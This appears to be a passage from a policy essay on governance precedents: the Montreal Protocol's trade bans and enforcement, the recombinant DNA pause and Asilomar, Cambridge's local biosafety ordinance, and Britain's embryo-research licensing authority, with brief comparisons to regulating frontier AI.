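Members can act on these reports through "adjustments", the most unusual part of the treaty's design. They can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a decision at one of their meetings, and no parliament has to ratify it. The decision normally binds every member six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. Members must first try for consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, though it must now include majorities of both the developing countries and the other members. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that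 ratify it.

By 1992 members had replaced the 50 per cent cut due in 1998 with a complete phase-out in 1996. The current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still allows uses that members agree are essential. It also let producers in rich countries keep supplying developing countries in amounts that shrank to zero in 2010.

### Why a country would join

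Protecting the ozone layer is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the effort to others, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A country that phases out CFCs bears the whole cost of doing so, while every country benefits. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the treaty's trade bans changed these incentives.

The following example uses invented numbers, but its reasoning follows the kind of model that Barrett uses, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) presents for students. Suppose that ten identical countries make and trade CFCs. Phasing them out costs a country 3 units and gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. Trade in the chemicals, their substitutes and the products that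 use them is worth 1 unit per trading partner. Under a trade ban, treaty members cannot trade these goods with non-members.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

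Without a trade ban, a country always loses 2 units by joining, however many others have joined. So nobody joins and each country gets 9 units, although each would get 16 if all ten took part. With a ban, a country gains by joining once six others have joined. If fewer have joined, the ban discourages joining, because a new member cuts itself off from most of its trading partners.

This turns joining into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most of the others are doing. The two stable outcomes are that every country joins or none does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that tying trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game at best. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a way to get enough countries to join that the rest will want to follow. The Montreal Protocol came into force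 only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no government risked being bound by a treaty with too few members to be effective.

The fund helped a little. If someone else pays the 3 units, a country in the example gains by joining once five others have joined, instead of six. But each rich country would prefer that the others pay. Barrett concludes that the payments partly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to make cuts to getting them to pay for other countries' cuts. Barrett also thinks the payments made the bans fairer, because without them a poor country with little interest in the ozone layer would have been penalized for refusing to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

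A threat to ban trade works only if other countries believe it, and they may doubt it because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry out the threat. If they had cut production but kept trading with non-members, factories would have moved to those countries and undone the cuts. The ban protected members from this problem, which is called leakage. Russia tested the threat in the 1990s by warning that it would miss its targets. The other members hinted that they might restrict its trade, and this was enough.

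India is probably the best evidence for the argument. It planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, when it could no longer trade with members and had been promised money if it joined. The case fits Barrett's theory, but the loss of trade and the offer of money came together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The case is also slightly at odds with Barrett's statement that members never had to impose the bans, because the import ban was already in force in 1990 and apparently affected India for two years.

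The treaty's trade bans had two aims: to bring in members and to keep industry from moving to countries outside the treaty. Brack, who studied the trade rules, found that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim was more important.

### Cheap substitutes and DuPont

A less flattering explanation for the treaty's success is that it required little. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) calls it a "best-case scenario" for CFC manufacturers, because they could profit from the replacements.

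DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. In 1986 the company began to support international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. The substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were still on sale. A large chemical company with a research laboratory could expect to profit from a rule that forced everyone to switch. Barrett accepts much of this, arguing that the producers were best placed to make the replacements, that the costs of switching were modest, and that the treaty replaced the CFC market with a new one.

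DuPont helped to make the ozone treaty possible, but it did not volunteer to phase out CFCs before governments had set limits. In early March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed in Montreal, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and nine days afterwards DuPont promised to stop production altogether. The profit it hoped to make from substitutes also depended on the government limits, so it is hard to separate profit and regulation fully as explanations.

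A stronger objection to Barrett's argument is the size of the benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports an official American estimate that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States' own cuts were worth far more to it than they cost, so it was never in a prisoners' dilemma. Small or poor countries gained much less from their own cuts, which would hardly change the radiation reaching their citizens. Barrett's argument explains the behaviour of these countries, and of those with factories that could have gained from leakage, much better than it explains the leadership of the United States.

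Economists have also disputed whether the treaty changed emissions or only formalized what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the path of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did change it. Earlier studies had found no independent effect.

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil, allows a nearly controlled comparison with CFCs. Gareau contrasts its delayed phase-out with the quick success on CFCs. Both were covered by the same treaty, trade rules and expert panels, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute for methyl bromide that they liked as well. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the United States stayed in the treaty and, under its rules, obtained exemptions that year for more than a third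 of its earlier use. The trade bans could keep a country in the treaty, but they did not stop it from bargaining for easier terms once the costs fell on a well-organised domestic industry.

### The results and the mystery of CFC-11

The treaty's members have ended about 99 per cent of the production of the chemicals it controls. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

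According to IISD, the treaty will have prevented 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it in the United States alone by 2100. Such estimates compare the world under the treaty with one in which CFC use kept growing without any controls. The United States had good reason to cut CFC use on its own, so the estimates probably include some benefits that would have come without the treaty.

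The treaty also created a problem, because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. But CFCs warm the climate too, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the Montreal Protocol had reduced greenhouse gases four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to.

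The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. Old refrigerators and foam still leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink every year. The team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was making the gas illegally.

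Scientists matched surges of CFC-11 at measuring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with the direction of the wind. In 2019 they traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not trace the rest because large parts of the world have no station near enough. Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

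The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 annual global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2018 average, and back to roughly the level of a decade earlier. The other members did not need to impose trade sanctions.

The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, much as nuclear inspectors before 1991 relied on what a state declared. Fortunately, CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source, so anyone with a good enough instrument can detect a large breach from outside the country responsible. Even so, the illegal production went on for about five years before scientists reported it.

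### What 224 studies found about other treaties

Most treaties have a much weaker record. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian lawyer and health researcher, and colleagues published the first systematic synthesis of research on whether treaties achieve their intended effects. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and sorted through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

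The studies measured very different things, from child labour to trade flows. The team therefore converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and then compared treaties in six fields. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the combined results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences if they break them.

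Outside trade and finance, the team tested four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defined it as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. The finding agrees with Barrett's view of the ozone treaty, and it is a discouraging sign for agreements that only require countries to report on themselves.

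The team had planned in advance to compare treaties by enforcement, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result. But their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the final result uses a narrower definition.

There are other reasons for caution. A z-statistic shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a trivial effect can score highly if the study is large enough. The 53 treaties are a tiny and uneven sample of more than 250,000, and some of those without a measurable effect may only lack good studies. Enforcement was also not assigned to treaties at random. If governments accept penalties mainly where they already mean to comply, adding penalties to another treaty would do less than the comparison suggests. Barrett also warns that governments facing real penalties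 may weaken the obligations.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already begun to change. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, possibly because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. The Montreal Protocol partly fits this pattern, since 24 countries signed a text that almost 200 later adopted.

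Some treaties without penalties appear to have worked. The Geneva Protocol of 1991 is a European agreement to cut volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog. It had no enforcement mechanism, but according to research summarised by LSE, emissions in the countries that ratified it were 20 per cent lower after ten years than in a comparison group. The same research finds that earlier studies tended to underestimate the effects of the Helsinki Protocol, a similar agreement on sulphur. If such errors are common, the 2022 synthesis will contain some of them from the studies it combined.

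## Recombinant DNA: a pause by scientists and a review by a city

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked their colleagues throughout the world to stop doing certain experiments with recombinant DNA. No treaty or law required biologists to comply, and the eleven could not punish anyone who refused, but biologists complied. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes that leave matching ends, then joining the pieces. They put the result into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides.

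Alarm over recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan from Berg's student, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Some batches of polio vaccine had already exposed people to SV40 with no visible rise in cancer, but nobody knew what a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes might do.

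By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian scientists, had found an easier way to join DNA. They combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the other participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

### The pause of 1974

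The study produced a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that *E. coli* might pass the new genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write safety rules, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

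Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments had agreed to wait. The letter also left most of molecular biology unrestricted. The signers asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third type of experiment, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a federal ethics commission, Cook-Deegan reports no known violations of the pause. Cook-Deegan attributes the restraint first to real concern about the hazard, and then to a growing understanding that a breach could make the public lose trust in scientists.

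### Who went to Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, and Berg had settled the final list. Journalists could attend only if they published nothing until the meeting was over.

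The agenda was narrow too. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, excluded biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings from the discussion. The organisers did include a session on law and ethics, where the scientists seem to have been most impressed by a lawyer's account of how courts might hold them liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this account made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement.

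On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. When Berg put the whole statement to a vote, only four or five people opposed it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the 1974 letter. Watson had already called for ending the pause without adopting the strict rules that one working group proposed, and Cohen refused to endorse a text without seeing its final wording.

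### Matching containment to risk

The statement's main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that they can hardly survive or spread if they get out. The Asilomar Conference set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
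|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing strains allowed until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
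| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Thoroughly tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |

Under the biological containment standard that NIH later called EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should be able to keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about ten that could do so, and a spill of 10 litres would leave about 100,000. The statement accordingly asked scientists not to grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product, and to defer experiments with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

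The participants knew that their estimates were partly guesswork, so they recommended strict protection at first, to be revised as scientists learned more. This was a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because overly strict rules can be loosened later, but an organism that has spread may be impossible to recall.

### Rules attached to grants

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

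The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, but they were not law. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. Private companies using their own money could ignore them, although most complied, according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress.

Cook-Deegan describes two known breaches of the rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the gene for rat insulin using carrier DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe than the first. The public found out only when *Science* ran the story in September. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients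 abroad. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. Withdrawing grants could therefore hurt a scientist badly, but NIH relied heavily on universities to tell it what was happening.

### Why Congress passed no law

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". In 1976 the Senate passed his bill for a commission to study new biomedical research, but the House did not. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 distinct bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Kennedy's next bill would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported. Six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology, according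 to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

One reason was that the danger had begun to seem smaller. In 1977 scientists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Several scientists who had warned of the danger now lobbied against the strictest provisions, according to the journalist Walter Sullivan in *Legislative the Laboratories*.

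Another dispute was over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, as universities wanted. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Spivak and colleagues also suggest that the technology's benefits were becoming obvious, since by 1978 scientists could make human insulin in bacteria. With no accident to revive public fear, Congress had little reason to force through a compromise. A more modest bill in 1980, which would have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed.

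NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages. It issued a looser version in December 1978 and added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Baltimore and another scientist proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

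### Cambridge holds a hearing

The most thorough public review took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory with P3 physical containment, the second-highest level. Some Harvard biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. A local weekly newspaper covered the dispute, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, called public hearings.

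The first took place on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to a film transcript, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). Councillors wanted to know whether there was any risk at all, and the scientists replied with probabilities. Cambridge Day (2026), a local newspaper, reports in a 50-year retrospective that this was poorly received. The scientists' earlier caution also worked against them. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls people assuming that scientists would not have accepted limits unless the work was dangerous.

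On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Work at lower containment levels continued at Harvard and MIT. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of radical scientists, objected that this work might be just as dangerous. It also complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides at both hearings.

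### A jury of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why the board would include neither scientists nor campaigners. He thought that knowledgeable scientists had probably made up their minds already, and that supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He therefore chose nine residents "from different walks of life", selecting them personally rather than by lot. They included the health commissioner, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a former mayor and a scholar of urban policy.

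The board had to decide whether P3 research would endanger public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, examine laboratory designs and ask for reports from the universities' safety committees. It met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. The city extended the moratorium while the board worked, and the pause lasted seven months in all.

In December the board reached much the same conclusion as NIH, unanimously recommending that the research be allowed under the NIH guidelines with extra local safeguards. Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board to The Harvard Crimson. Wald said it had been highly successful in "educating itself". Approval from someone on the losing side is good evidence that the process was fair, though it does not show that the laypeople on the board had judged the risk correctly.

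On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then passed the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit of protest. Councillor Barbara Ackerman argued that a ban would only drive scientists to "their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. It also went further than the guidelines:

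- It required EK2 bacteria or safer for all P3 experiments and banned anything that NIH considered too hazardous for that combination.
- Laboratories had to train their staff, check the purity of their bacteria and try to detect laboratory organisms in workers' intestines.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative, and a new city committee would review every project and visit laboratories.
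- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change. The ordinance stayed in force because Congress never passed a law overriding local rules.

### What happened to research and industry

The ordinance delayed some recombinant DNA research in Cambridge and moved a little of it elsewhere, but most of it continued. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the experiment needed P4 containment.

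In 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacture, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. The city later adopted stricter rules for companies than for universities. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened its first American facility in Cambridge in 1983, and in 2026 about 130 biotechnology companies held permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that local oversight had been part of the city's appeal.

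The city's growth shows that strict rules did not drive the industry away, but it is weaker evidence that they attracted it. Lipson helps run the system, and Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, already worked at Harvard. Access to scientists from Harvard and MIT was probably a much stronger attraction. Clear rules may still have helped, because a company with a permit could be fairly confident that the council would not suddenly stop its work.

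### Whether scientists should have regulated themselves

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists stopped promising work before anyone had been hurt and then wrote rules that others could revise. No known public health crisis has followed from recombinant DNA research, but this does not prove that the rules prevented one, since the original dangers now look exaggerated. For that reason, some scientists came to regard the exercise as a mistake. Time's *Doomsday* judged that the meeting had inflamed the public fear it was meant to calm.

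In an open letter handed out at Asilomar, the group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The scientists also had more at stake than their research. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped to found the company Genentech in 1976. Commercial ownership was not on the meeting's agenda.

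Leaving weapons out of the Asilomar discussions looks worse in hindsight. When a Soviet delegate told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, the Soviet Union was already building Biopreparat, which would use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. A debate at Asilomar would hardly have exposed that programme, though. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines because the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it.

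The narrow agenda let 150 people agree on laboratory safety in three and a half days. They could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings or the ownership of genes in that time, and molecular biologists had no special authority on either subject. The criticism about consent is harder to answer, since the public gained a say only afterwards, and mostly because places like Cambridge insisted on it.

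In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting. This time the organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists, and put biological weapons and the use of AI in biology on the agenda. The meeting produced separate appeals instead of one set of rules.

One of the subjects was mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally attack bacteria. They called on scientists not to create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and on funders not to support the attempt. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror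 cells. As in 1974, the warning came from people with the relevant skills, but this time they asked for an open-ended halt. They also had less to give up, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium and useful research on individual mirror molecules could continue.

### What frontier AI shares with recombinant DNA

The pause of 1974 was unusually easy to keep. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories in the United States depended on NIH, which could make the agreement a condition of funding. The pause also lasted only seven months. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have respected a much longer or more burdensome restriction, given the rewards for cloning the first mammalian genes.

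Like early recombinant DNA research, frontier AI is concentrated in a small number of laboratories, and some of their executives have called for a slowdown. But unlike that research, it has no single public funder, because the leading developers rely on private money. A short pause would also do more damage to a company acting alone. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured in 2026, a company that stopped for seven months while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of nearly four.

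The biologists could also partly determine by experiment whether weakened *E. coli* could survive and spread outside the laboratory. The results gave NIH a reason to relax the rules. AI developers have no agreed test that would show when a pause could safely end.

For privately funded research, the Cambridge ordinance is a more useful precedent than the NIH guidelines, because it applied to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it. But biotechnology companies had a strong reason to stay near Harvard and MIT. An AI developer can train its models in a data centre hundreds of miles from its researchers, so a city that passed a similar ordinance could lose the data centre without affecting the model.

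## Human embryo research in Britain: a licensing authority with public consultation

The Cambridge review board judged one type of research in one city. Britain has a permanent national body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), that does similar work for human embryo research. Since 1991 it has been a crime to experiment on a human embryo without a licence from the HFEA. Doctors and researchers cannot form a majority of its members.

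Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in the womb. The technique let scientists watch the first days of human development, and it often left spare embryos. No British law covered their use. In July 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Six of its 16 members were doctors, but only one member, the biologist Anne McLaren, ran a laboratory that studied how embryos develop. The others included lawyers, social workers and a theologian. At Asilomar, by contrast, most voters were specialists in the field.

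### Why the committee chose a number of days

The committee could not find a moral principle that everyone would accept. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes the range of opinion. Some people hold that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, so destroying it for research is wrong whatever the benefit. Others see it as a collection of cells. Gradualists think its moral status grows as it develops. This view fits most people's intuitions but gives no obvious point at which research should stop.

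The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) argued that weighing benefits against harms could not settle what should be allowed, because a procedure might be unacceptable however useful it was. But it found that people who disagreed about almost everything else still wanted some limit. It held that the law could set a minimum standard for everyone, and people with stricter views could follow their own rules in private.

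The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has embedded itself in the womb. The committee chose 14 days. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is arguably not yet an individual. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that an American ethics board had already proposed 14 days in 1979, linking the limit to implantation.

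Warnock preferred a number of days to a stage of development because everyone could apply it in the same way, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*. Two scientists might disagree about whether the streak had appeared, but "everyone can count up to 14", she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). The eventual law used both measures. It forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the streak appears, and it treats the streak as having appeared by day 14 at the latest, not counting time in storage, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body. Inspectors can therefore check compliance from dated records. The nuclear inspectors' figure of 8 kg of plutonium is similar in that it gives them something definite to look for, although neither number marks a sharp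 natural boundary.

In a passage quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*, the committee also called for a statutory licensing body and for any unauthorised use of an embryo to be a criminal offence. Three members opposed all research on embryos and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the recommendation to allow this had a majority of only nine to seven.

### From a near-ban to the Act of 1990

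The House of Commons at first supported a ban on embryo research, voting 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister. The bill would have banned creating or keeping a human embryo except to help a particular woman have a child, and doctors would have needed a minister's permission for each patient. The government gave the bill none of its own parliamentary time. Opponents used up the time the bill did have, partly with a long debate about a by-election, and it lapsed.

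That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected IVF clinics and approved research projects. It had no legal power, but it gave Parliament a working model to copy. The government moved more slowly, and the Commons was still debating a policy paper on the subject three and a half years after Warnock reported (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1988).

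The government offered Parliament two versions of the key clause, one banning embryo research and one allowing it under licence. Members voted without party instructions. In February 1990 the House of Lords chose licensed research by 234 votes to 80, and in April the Commons did so by 364 to 193.

Support for embryo research in the Commons rose from 66 votes in 1985 to 364 in 1990. Higher turnout explains part of the change, since 304 MPs voted in 1985 and 557 in 1990, and a general election had replaced some MPs between the votes. But the number opposed also fell, from 238 to 193. Scientists and patients had lobbied hard in the intervening years. Days before the 1990 vote, a London team that included the fertility specialist Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for genetic disease, which gave MPs an example of the research's benefits.

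Warnock called the 14-day limit "the only reason" the bill "managed to get through Parliament", according to BioEdge. She had an obvious interest in this explanation, and the new evidence of benefit probably mattered too. Still, a fixed limit made the bill easier to accept for members who were uneasy about research but did not want to ban it.

### How the authority licenses research

In the Act, Parliament set the outer limits itself and left decisions within them to the HFEA. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo beyond the 14-day limit or to put a human embryo in an animal, and anyone who does either can go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who does research within the limits but without a licence faces up to two years in prison.

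Researchers apply for a separate licence for each project. They must show that the work serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that they need human embryos to do it. An ethics committee must approve the project, outside scientists review it, and inspectors visit the laboratory. An HFEA committee then decides whether to grant the licence. A licence lasts for up to three years, and inspectors return to check the work and records. The people whose eggs and sperm produced the embryos must have consented in writing.

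The law also guarantees lay members a majority. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or have worked with embryos, and people with either background must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats. Baroness Deech, a lawyer who once chaired the authority, recalled in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 that its members had included "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress" (Hansard (2026)). Ministers appoint the members, so, like the Cambridge board, they are not a random sample of the public. Unlike that board, the lay members sit alongside specialists and make decisions with legal force.

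In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit genes in spare IVF embryos to learn which ones early development depends on. The HFEA approved the project less than five months later, in February 2016, on condition that an ethics committee also approved it. This was the first time a national regulator had approved such an experiment. The law prohibited anyone from placing the edited embryos in a womb.

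The HFEA can enforce its research rules more easily because it also licenses the IVF clinics that supply most research embryos. A scientist who wanted to work in secret would usually need help from a clinic that has to account for every embryo it stores. A regulator set up under one of the American bills to license AI models would need a similar point of control, perhaps the supply of advanced chips.

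### Mitochondrial donation, from laboratory to birth

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. A team in Newcastle developed a treatment in which doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with that from the mother's. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria mostly from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

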